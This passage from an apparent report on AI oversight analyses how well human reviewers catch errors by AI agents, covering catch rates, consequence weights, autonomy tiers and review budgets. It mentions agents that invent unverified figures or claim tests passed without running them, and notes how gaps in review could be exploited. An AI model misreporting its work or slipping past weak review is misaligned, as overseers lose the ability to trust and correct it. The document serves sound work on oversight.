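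In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how confident they are would therefore reveal little about what they missed. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

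Almost everything needed to find the defects was on the screen, and in 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required checks. Most of those who missed a defect had checked the work, but not the part that was wrong. The formula counts these misses as lost diligence, because a competent and unhurried reviewer could presumably have done better. That term is a little unfair to the participants, and telling them to check more would probably not have helped much.

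The second half of the experiment supports this. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but more of their checks tested a requirement that mattered. Practice may explain part of the gain. Suspicion may also have contributed, since one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap, which a reviewer at work has less reason to expect.

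Dissanayake and colleagues didn't measure what experts with unlimited time would find, so the study can't separate $v$ from $c$. This matters because participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the Conflicts task. The Conflicts defect may have been nearly invisible to anyone, or visible to a person who knew where to look. Skill seemed to help. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The tasks were also short, some participants felt they were unimportant, and the researchers had planted the defects.

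### Does more information help?

Giving the reviewer more material can raise reviewability, but the extra reading time can raise $v$ and lower $c$. If a fuller record raises reviewability from 60% to 90% and the extra reading cuts diligence from 50% to 30%, the catch rate falls from 30% to 27%.

The best evidence that fuller records reveal more comes from AI auditors, which don't get tired. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested them on papers written by automated research systems. With only the finished paper, the auditors lacked the information to identify flaws reliably. When they also had the logs and code, they did significantly better on all four kinds of flaw tested. One of these was selectively reporting favourable results, which is hard to detect without the discarded ones.

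Reviewers often can't get such records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution records or random seeds (the starting numbers for random number generation) needed to reproduce a run.

People gain less from a detailed record than the AI auditors did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants found the agent's display of steps, explanations and screenshots long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. For example, when the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket to an aquarium, it estimated one. This happened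 to six participants, and three of them noticed.

The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a list of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake easy, because the steps can be sensible even if the agent carried one out badly. However, each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

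In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and compared this design with the original display.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
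| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Based on these counts, the small gain in accuracy seems to have come entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers, a little faster, and became more confident about the ones they missed. With 12 participants, the estimates of these differences are imprecise.

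The extra confidence probably arose because the new display made the agent's record easier to read, though no more accurate. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, including any it had recorded wrongly.

Explanations and sources differ in a similar way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a chatbot explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Explanations that contained inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers too. A source or a contradiction gives the reader something to compare with the answer, while a consistent explanation only restates it. But links lead the reader down the path the agent took, as one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues'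 participants complained, and don't show what it would have found elsewhere.

The most useful addition therefore seems to be evidence that the agent didn't write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result for which the log contains no action that could have verified it. If an agent claims "all tests pass", an ordinary program could search the log for a test run, and the reviewer would read one extra line instead of 59 actions. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have reached the error in 74% of their failed runs. That figure has the same weakness as their 33% for human review, since nobody reran the tasks with such a checker.

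A reviewer can sometimes spot an error using a cue from the subject matter. At the biology laboratory, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could see this at a glance without reading the agent's reasoning. Passi and Singh use such cases to argue for selective rather than exhaustive transparency. The plot wouldn't have exposed labels that were off by one frame, though, so a reviewer who relies on a few cues has to know which errors those cues don't reveal.

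In the coding experiment, tests aimed at a particular requirement were far more useful than general checks. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 tasks where they ran such a test, and in 2 of the other 31. Better programmers may simply have been more likely to run these tests. Even so, showing reviewers which requirements the automatic checks leave untested would take little effort. Dissanayake and colleagues propose this but haven't tried it.

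The interviewed developers' own remedy was to divide large tasks into changes that each affected only a few files and that they could test separately. This probably makes the work easier to review, but no study here measured by how much. It also requires more approvals, and Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after they had answered fifty prompts. Dividing the work can hide conflicts between the pieces. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later, and each part might pass review alone. A company that divides its agents' work this way should plant some errors that are visible only when a reviewer sees two of the pieces together.

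## Weighting each review by its consequence and combining the measures

Reviewability and diligence together give a catch rate, which treats a spelling mistake in an invoice the same as a payment to the wrong account. To measure how much loss a review prevents, a company also needs a *consequence weight* for each kind of item. This weight is the loss the company should expect from releasing a faulty item, allowing for whether anyone can undo the damage.

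### How people grade consequences

Most schemes are based on how bad the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can reverse it. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents' awareness of risk, grades these properties separately. Sending leaked credentials to one person has the same "harm intensity" as sending them to a thousand, but a different scale. Reversibility covers both whether someone can restore the data and whether anyone can undo the real-world effects. For example, a company can restore a deleted customer list from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a leaked one.

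Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of five criteria for deciding where people should approve actions, because an error that a company can undo becomes just a cost. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, classes a consequence as high if it is severe or irreversible, so a modest but irreversible harm gets the same strict treatment as a large one. Safeguards don't lower that classification, and they shouldn't lower the weights used to measure review either. If a company gave payments a lower weight because a person approves them, it would be crediting the reviewer before finding out what she catches.

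The weight should also leave out how likely a fault is. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, covers what untrusted content an agent reads, what actions it can take and how far the damage could spread. The first is mainly about the chance of trouble and the last about its size. Combining them makes sense for an overall judgement of an agent, but if the weight combined them too, a formula that multiplied it by the chance of a fault would count that chance twice.

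### Twelve classes of action

The Agent Reliability Profile, a standard that Hsu and colleagues proposed for banks in September 2026, sorts agents' actions into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence.

| Class | Example | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Run a simulation | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email or code | Fully |
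| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest how to close a case | Fully |
| A5 Write to internal records | Open a pull request | Yes |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Merge code | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within limits | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
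| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Deploy to live systems | No, and it adds further risk |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Give another agent credentials | It extends what the agent can do |

A bank can assign most of these classes from records it already keeps, such as permissions and tool logs. But a class is too broad to serve as a weight, since a $5 refund and a $5 million transfer are in the same class because both move funds. Hsu and colleagues therefore also record other properties, including the sensitivity of the data, the effect on customers and markets, and the range of people affected. An agent that only reads data is in the lowest class, but it can pose a much higher risk if the data is sensitive.

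Agents that work together can also carry out an action that none of them could perform alone, such as when one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. The final reviewer should judge her approval by the actions it will trigger. Opening a pull request is A5 and merging it is A6, but if the company automatically deploys merged code, approving the merge is in effect an A11 decision.

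*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which is about insuring agents' errors, scores actions from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to reverse. Reading scores 0, writing to a file with saved versions 0.10, deleting something restorable 0.70, sending an email 0.80, completing a financial transaction 0.90 and deleting something permanently 1. Companies should override these defaults where backups or approval steps change what they can undo. Ranking an email above a restorable deletion seems right, but the exact numbers are judgements, and a company could defend quite different ones.

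### Anthropic's scale from 0 to 10

Anthropic used a single severity scale to compare real Claude Code sessions under manual and automatic approval. A fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10.

The harm scale combines severity, reach and reversibility, so two sessions can both score 7 for different reasons. Anthropic compared the share of sessions at 7 or above, which relies only on the order of the scores. Averaging the scores would only make sense if the step from 0 to 1 were as large as the step from 9 to 10, and nothing in the definitions supports that. The gap between the two kinds of session held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 7.

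Graders may disagree about which category an action belongs in. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three roles and grade 125 agent actions in each. The model called 45 of the actions safe in its cautious role and 87 in its pragmatic role. Human graders may agree more or less than that, so a company should have two people grade the same sample before it relies on the weights.

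### The share of loss prevented

The measure below is an illustration built from ordinary risk arithmetic, not an established standard. For each class of item it takes the number of items $n$, the fault rate $e$, the loss from releasing a faulty item $s$, the reviewability $v$ and the diligence $c$. The *share of loss prevented* is

$$\frac{\sum n\,e\,s\,v\,c}{\sum n\,e\,s}.$$

In each class, $n \times e$ is the expected number of faulty items. Multiplying that number by $s$ gives the loss if the company released them all, and multiplying that loss by the working catch rate, $v \times c$, gives the part that review prevents.

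Srivastava similarly breaks expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. Here $e$ is the probability of a failure, and $s$ combines the other two. A company that sends $10,000 to the wrong supplier may recover most of it, so $s$ is the amount it should expect to lose, not the amount it sent.

$e$, $v$ and $c$ all refer to items that have already passed the agents' own checks, and a rejection counts only if it stops the item. Srivastava gives human oversight no credit until someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload.

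The denominator includes unreviewed items. Otherwise a company could review only its easiest items and report how well it did on those. In the example that follows, reviewing only routine items would prevent 45% of the loss from routine items, but only 3% of the total loss.

### The 400 items, weighted by loss

The hypothetical company's agents finish 400 items a day, and 2% of the items in each class are faulty. One unit of loss is the loss from one routine fault, and all the values of $s$, $v$ and $c$ are invented.

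| | Routine | Moderate | Irreversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items, $n$ | 360 | 36 | 4 | 400 |
| Loss per faulty item, $s$ | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | |
| Reviewability, $v$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| Diligence, $c$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Faulty items | 7.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Faulty items caught | 3.24 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 3.4 |
| Expected loss without review | 7.2 | 14.4 | 80 | 101.6 |
| Loss prevented | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

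A person approves every item, and the reviewers catch about 42% of the errors but prevent only about 10% of the expected loss. The four irreversible items account for 79% of that loss, and reviewers catch only 6% of the errors in them.

Now suppose the two reviewers examine only the 36 moderate and 4 irreversible items. Their 720 minutes allow 18 minutes for each, enough to open the underlying records. Assume that this raises $v$ and $c$ to 0.8 and 0.5 for moderate items, and to 0.9 and 0.8 for irreversible ones. The loss prevented is then

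$$14.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \;+\; 80 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 63.4,$$

or about 62% of the total. The share of items reviewed falls from 100% to 10%, and the share of errors caught falls from 42% to 4%. A manager who watched either of those figures would conclude that review had collapsed.

An agent can continue other work during a longer review. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that traces which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and carries out the others.

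Nearly all of the improvement comes from the four irreversible items, which take 72 of the 720 minutes. If the reviewers spent 18 minutes on each of those items and spread the other 648 minutes over the remaining 396, they would have 98 seconds for each of these instead of 108. Provided they caught faults in the 396 at the original rates, they would again prevent about 62% of the loss and still catch 43% of the errors. The example strongly supports spending longer on irreversible items, but it gives much weaker support for ignoring the rest.

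### How fragile the result is

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption changed | Loss prevented, reviewing all 400 | Loss prevented, reviewing 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 62% |
| An irreversible fault costs 100, not 1,000 | 21% | 39% |
| An irreversible fault costs 10,000 | 7% | 71% |
| 18-minute reviews of irreversible items reach a diligence of 0.4, not 0.8 | 10% | 34% |
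| 18-minute reviews are no better than short ones | 10% | 7% |
| The three losses are 1, 2 and 4 | 39% | 9% |

Halving one reviewer habit on four items a day nearly halves the result. If the extra time has no effect, selective review is worse than reviewing everything. The case for selective review therefore depends on what reviewers catch in 18 minutes, so the company has to measure it.

A simulation by Turan gives some theoretical support for expecting an improvement. It modeled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then tires. When every action went to that reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That figure fell to 42% at the best setting, which sent 64% of actions for review. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and a different curve could move the best setting or remove the advantage.

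*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding how much human review an agent needs, suggests a useful way to report such uncertainty. It calculates the lowest effectiveness of review at which an arrangement would still meet its target. If the hypothetical company wants to prevent half of its expected loss by reviewing 40 items, its reviewers must catch at least 56% of the faults in irreversible items.

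The assumed catch rate of 72% is higher, but if the company measured that rate over 25 weeks, it still couldn't be confident of meeting its target. Suppose it plants one irreversible error a week and its reviewers catch 18 of the 25. The 95% interval for the catch rate then runs from 52% to 86%. Even if every other number in the formula is exact, the share of loss prevented could be anywhere from 47% to 73%.

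The example also assumes the same fault rate in every class. A company might do better by reviewing the items where an error would be serious and is also likely. Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, sending each agent's least confident answers to a person. Two systems had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. These percentages depend on an assumption about how well people would review, but they show that an agent's ability to flag its own doubtful cases can affect how much human review it needs.

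### Losses without a price

Some harms have no agreed price. A company can estimate the cost of a late delivery, but pricing an injury or a leaked medical record means choosing a figure that many people would reject. Srivastava records consequences in twelve categories, from physical safety to reputation, and does not convert the non-monetary ones into money to add them up.

The formula still works within a category that has its own unit, such as hours of lost service or number of people affected. For a category without a natural unit, the company can estimate how often faults will cause harm at or above a stated level, such as the exposure of any patient's record, and report that separately. The drawback is that one arrangement may prevent more outages while another prevents more leaks. A manager then has to choose between them openly, which is better than leaving the choice to whoever set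 a conversion rate between outages and leaks.

Some actions shouldn't depend on a weighted total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a risk score must not replace fixed checks on non-negotiable rules, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval. The score can determine whether an action that the rules permit needs extra approval or logging.

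### Ratings treated as quantities

Engineers have long calculated a "risk priority number" by rating a fault's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three ratings. The ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank faults without measuring how far apart they are. A fault with a severity of 8 is worse than one with a 4, but it may be a hundred times worse rather than twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

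Newer schemes for agents have the same fault. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) multiplies an impact rating from 1 to 10 by an autonomy rating from 1 to 5. An agent that can write directly to a trading system, with a short delay in which a person may step in, scores $10 \times 2 = 20$. An agent that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker, and whose routine actions nobody reviews, also scores $5 \times 4 = 20$. Renumbering the five autonomy levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep their order, but the second agent would then score 40 and look twice as risky as the first.

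Narayanan and Nagaraj do keep the number of tools from dominating the score, by capping the points for tools and giving them less weight. If they simply added points for each tool an agent can use, a harmless document indexer with 60 read-only tools would score 32, more than an agent that values collateral, at 29. The cap and lower weight put the indexer in the lowest tier, but Narayanan and Nagaraj still multiply the ratings.

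The share of loss prevented avoids this fault only if $s$ is an estimate of real loss. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, code low, medium and high severity as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones. They developed those values for scoring agents, not for allocating reviewers' time. If the hypothetical company used them for its three classes, the losses would be in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, as in the last row of the table above. Reviewing everything would then appear to prevent 39% of the loss and selective review only 9%, which reverses the earlier conclusion. A company that has only ratings should use them to sort items into queues, and multiply only once it has estimated real losses.

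### What an average can hide

Suppose three of the four irreversible items each day are payments and the fourth is a change to access permissions. The reviewers catch 96% of the faults in the payments and none of those in the permission changes. Their average catch rate for irreversible items is still 72%, and the share of loss prevented is still 62%, although anyone who discovers the gap can get a harmful permission change approved every time.

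For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the worst ratings to set an agent's risk tier. Its example of an agent that uses outside tools has an average risk score of only 2.08, but falls in the high-risk tier because it scores 3 for how far it reaches into other systems and for the ways data could leave.

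Hsu and colleagues report their measurements separately instead of combining them, and they use *floors*, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. The hypothetical company could require its reviewers to catch at least half of the faults in every class of irreversible action. Its original arrangement would fail because reviewers catch 6% of them. The selective arrangement would pass if judged on its average of 72%, but would fail once the company measured permission changes separately.

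Floors don't show how large the loss can be on a bad day. Expected loss is an average over many days, and on most days the company releases no irreversible fault. If faults occur independently, the company has about a 78% chance of releasing at least one irreversible fault in 20 working days when it reviews everything, and about a 36% chance when it reviews only the 40 weightier items.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst cases, and Chatrath and colleagues suggest it for work in which some failures matter far more than others. On the worst 5% of days, the company loses an average of a little over 1,000 units when it reviews everything and a little under 500 when it reviews selectively. On the worst 1% of days, it loses an average of more than 1,000 either way. Better review makes wrong payments less frequent, but reducing their size would require a limit on each payment.

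These figures depend on faults being independent, and agents' faults often aren't. Srivastava therefore also asks for the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that several safeguards share. The scenario doesn't need a probability, because the purpose is to find out whether the organisation could withstand the loss. For the hypothetical company, an agent might write the same wrong account number into all three of a day's payments while both reviewers rely on the same faulty supplier list.

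### Counting the same loss twice

If two people review each payment and each catches 72% of the faults, adding their catch rates gives an impossible 144%. Multiplying their miss rates gives a combined miss rate of about 8%, and so a catch rate of 92%, but only if their misses are independent. Without evidence of independence, Srivastava uses the widest possible range, 72% to 100%, because the reviewers might miss the same 28% of faults or have no misses in common. The company should claim 72% until it has measured how much their misses overlap.

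The company can also count a loss twice through the weight. For example, if it has already lowered $s$ because its bank recalls some wrong payments after release, it can't list the recalled money as a further saving.

### False alarms and small errors

The share of loss prevented ignores the cost of rejecting sound work. With a false-alarm rate $f$ and a cost $k$ for each false alarm, the net benefit is

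$$\sum n\,e\,s\,v\,c \;-\; \sum n\,(1-e)\,f\,k.$$

Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound items, and each wrong rejection causes half as much loss as a routine fault. Reviewing all 400 items produces about 20 false alarms a day, which add 9.8 units of loss and almost cancel the 10.6 units prevented. Reviewing 40 items produces about two false alarms, which add 1 unit. This calculation depends on its weights at least as much as the first one. Turan assigned a loss of 1 to sending a safe action for review and 50 to letting the most dangerous kind through, and found that the policy with the lowest total loss sent almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change that result.

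Selective review also lets small errors accumulate. The company would release 7.2 routine faults a day, or 1,800 in a year of 250 working days, which together cost almost as much as two irreversible ones. The formula already includes that loss if the faults are separate and their costs add up, but the faults may not be separate. If the agents apply a wrong tax rate to all 360 routine items, the company loses 360 units in a day, and nobody reviews those items.

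A gradual decline would be just as hard to detect. If the routine fault rate rose from 2% to 20%, the true share of loss prevented would fall from 62% to 38%, but the company would still report 62%. Srivastava proposes reserving part of the available effort for random audits and never treating a lack of reports from an unmonitored area as evidence of safety.

Such an audit can take little time. Checking ten routine items a day, at 1.8 minutes each, takes 18 minutes, as long as one of the longer reviews. Over 20 days the reviewers would check 200 items. With their usual catch rate of 45%, they would find about 2 faults if the fault rate were still 2% and about 18 if it had reached 20%.

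### Weights chosen to flatter

A company that chooses its own weights can improve its score without changing its reviews. In the original arrangement, lowering the loss assigned to an irreversible fault from 1,000 to 20 would raise the share of loss prevented from 10% to 26%. Splitting one large payment into fifty small ones that count as routine would have a similar effect and be harder to notice. A firm that sells software for selective review has the opposite incentive, because assigning a higher loss to irreversible faults makes its product look better.

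Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. Their remedies include classifying agents by evidence and treating claims without evidence as unproven, and they want pilot projects to test whether these remedies are enough. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the head of a business line assign each impact rating and the chief risk officer, or a delegate, countersign it. Srivastava requires a company to set its test thresholds before running the tests. Weights should also be set in advance, because anyone who already knows the catch rates can work out which weights would make the result look best.

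These rules don't make a weight correct, and two honest people could still disagree about whether a wrong payment is a hundred or a thousand times as bad as a routine fault. The company can publish its result for both values, along with the number of items, fault rate, reviewability and diligence for each class. A customer or regulator who rejects the company's weights can then recalculate the result with different ones.

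## What measured review changes: autonomy ratings and the placing of reviewers

A company that knows what its reviewers catch can describe more accurately how autonomous its agents are. It can also decide where people should step in, and where their approval adds so little that another safeguard would do more.

### How autonomy scales use human approval

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user. They name five levels after the user's role and illustrate all five with a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches. At level 2, the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3, the agent plans and does the work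 while the user comments and asks for changes. The user only approves at level 4 and only observes at level 5.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so the agent has the same model and tools at every level. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot.

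Other scales also depend on what people do, but their numbers don't match.

| Level | Feng and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues | Ghanem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Person does the task; agent only reads or suggests | Person does the task |
| 1 | User directs the work | Person starts each action | Agent proposes; person decides and acts |
| 2 | User and agent share the work | Person approves every material action | Person approves each action |
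| 3 | User gives feedback and direction | Person steps in when the agent asks | Agent acts within preset limits; person can veto and audits a sample |
| 4 | User approves | Nobody approves at the time; person hears afterwards | People hear afterwards or not at all |
| 5 | User observes | – | – |

"Level 4" can therefore mean that a person approves the work or that nobody does, so a company that quotes a level should say which scale it is using.

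A more serious difficulty is that a level based on design stays the same however carelessly people approve the agent's work. That suits a developer choosing how an agent should work, but it can mislead a customer who wants to know whether anyone checks the output. The *effective autonomy level* is the autonomy a system has in practice, given how people actually approve its work. If the approver of a level 4 agent accepts everything without reading it, she is in effect an observer, and the agent is working at level 5.

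### When approval doesn't count

The Agent Reliability Profile, the standard that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks, rates a system by how it behaves in use. Its tiers, T0 to T4, depend on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it can't continue.

At T2, a person approves every material action and sees which record or other resource it will affect. For example, a loan agent gathers a customer's credit history and fills in the application, but pauses before each change to the bank's systems. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A trade-surveillance agent might close minor alerts itself and pass on any that involve a restricted security. At T4, the agent acts without approval inside limits that software enforces, as when a system blocks fraudulent card payments within milliseconds. If the agent fails, it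 must fall back to a safe state that the bank has tested. If nobody has specified an agent's limits or fallback, it gets the status U, for "unprofiled", instead of a tier.

The approval rule separates T2 systems from T3 systems. A system is rated T2 only if its approval log shows signs of real review, such as time spent, edits and rejections. If the log shows that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the system is rated T3, whatever its settings.

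The evidence for T2 also includes what the approval screen displayed, a quality check on a sample of reviews, and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. Even when an independent assessor tests everything else, the bank has to supply its own logs, because tests done elsewhere can't show how its staff handle approvals.

Under this rule, a system's rating can change without any change to the software. Suppose a bank allows agents to prepare payments only at T2. If its reviewers get busier and start approving payments without really checking them, the agent breaks the bank's policy.

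A higher tier isn't necessarily more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues point out that a well-designed T4 system with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system that relies on an unreliable person. By the same reasoning, T3 may be too generous a rating for a system whose reviewer rubber-stamps its requests. A T3 agent asks for help only when something is wrong, but an agent set up for T2 asks about everything, so the reviewer can't tell which requests are dangerous just from being asked. If she approves every request on reflex, the system has neither a working human fallback nor the tested safe state of T4, and U would be a better rating.

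### What the rule leaves unsettled

Hsu and colleagues don't set the thresholds. They acknowledge that the link between the log's indicators and the tiers needs testing in practice. Their open questions include which patterns in a log show careful review, how the minimum standard should differ between fields, and whether tests of complacency predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. Until someone answers these questions, two assessors could read the same log and assign different tiers.

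A rule based on the log alone could also demote a careful expert who quickly approves sound proposals. A catch rate is a better basis, but it needs a threshold too, and a decision about who bears the burden of proof. If the threshold is 50%, 12 catches out of 20 planted errors are too few to establish whether reviewers meet the standard. It seems right to put the burden on the company, since Hsu and colleagues already treat claims without evidence as unprofiled.

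One tier for a whole system can also hide large differences between kinds of action. When the hypothetical company's reviewers examine all 400 items, they catch 45% of the faults in routine items and 6% of those in irreversible ones. In effect, the agents have the most autonomy over irreversible actions, where their errors do the most harm. A separate rating for each class of action would show this difference.

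### Agents that approve one another

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever first asks for an agent's services, which can be another agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, so the chatbot is the medical agent's user. This definition helps describe who controls what in a group of agents, but it means that the "approver" of a level 4 agent may be software.

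Suppose a coding agent needs a reviewing agent's approval for every change. The coding agent has little autonomy from the reviewer, yet the pair may run all night without a person seeing anything. A rating for a self-supervising agent system therefore has to reflect how much the whole system depends on people. The tiers that Hsu and colleagues use do this, because only a person's approval counts towards T2. They also require a record of which agents may delegate tasks or pass credentials to others.

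Mutual checks can make such a system much safer without reducing its autonomy from people. In the earlier example, the agents' checks reduced the company's faulty items from 8 a day to about 0.9, while people at the company examined no more of the work than before. If the company then withdrew its reviewers, the system would be more autonomous and still release fewer faulty items than it did with reviewers and no internal checks.

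Ghanem treats a good independent check as a reason to allow an agent more autonomy. A checking agent built on the same model doesn't count as one, however many copies the company runs.

More agents can also leave people with less control. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They argue that delegation between agents speeds up work and leaves an operator less time to step in before a failure has consequences. They conclude that an operator's presence does not establish human oversight.

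Richard and colleagues did not assess how well people can supervise these systems, partly because that requires experiments on people that their review didn't cover. They add that an operator can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance is stable enough to measure. This is a problem for companies whose agents change every few weeks, because a reviewer's sense of what usually goes wrong may be out of date.

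### Counts of human involvement

Companies often describe their use of AI by how much of the work involved a person. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then review. The AI share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. The figure shows how much code the developers have to review, but not how long they spend reviewing it or what they find.

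Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. This is more informative than a count of approvals because it counts the changes that needed a person. But an engineer who writes one sentence of instructions might count the same as one who rewrites half the code. Someone can also steer a change at the start without examining the result. The figure doesn't show whether the other 12% were spelling corrections or changes to important systems.

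Such a percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to oversight. If people steer 880 of 1,000 changes, and agents then make another 1,000 small formatting fixes unaided, the share of changes with human involvement falls from 88% to 44%, although people do as much as before.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). By this he meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement is compatible with the 88%, because people can steer most changes while AI does much of the work on each one. The lab could show what the steering achieves by publishing how often a person's involvement changed the result, and by comparing the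 faults later found in changes made with and without human involvement.

### The least review that meets a target

Measurement can also show how much review an agent needs. Chatrath and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI designed their READY method to find the cheapest oversight policy (a rule for when a person steps in) that meets a reliability target.

One of their questions about patients' records was whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A clinician is supposed to review any answer whose stated confidence falls below a threshold, and the rest go out unreviewed. If $u$ is the share of cases reviewed, $a$ the share of unreviewed answers that are right, and $h$ the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

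$$\text{reliability} = (1-u)\,a + u\,h.$$

If each review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the smallest $u$ that meets the target. Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, and tested it on 375 others. A policy passed only if the lower end of its confidence range met the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies passed with this margin and only 46% without it.

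GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were nearly equal in accuracy, but reaching 76% reliability required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's.

Comparing agents at a single target can mislead, though. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to which answers were correct, yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Many of an agent's answers share the same stated confidence, so moving the threshold can send a large block of cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only policy that met its target sent every case to a person.

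All these results assume that 90% of reviewed cases end up right. Chatrath and colleagues did not measure that figure, but they recalculated the results with other values.

| Reviewed cases assumed to end up right | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

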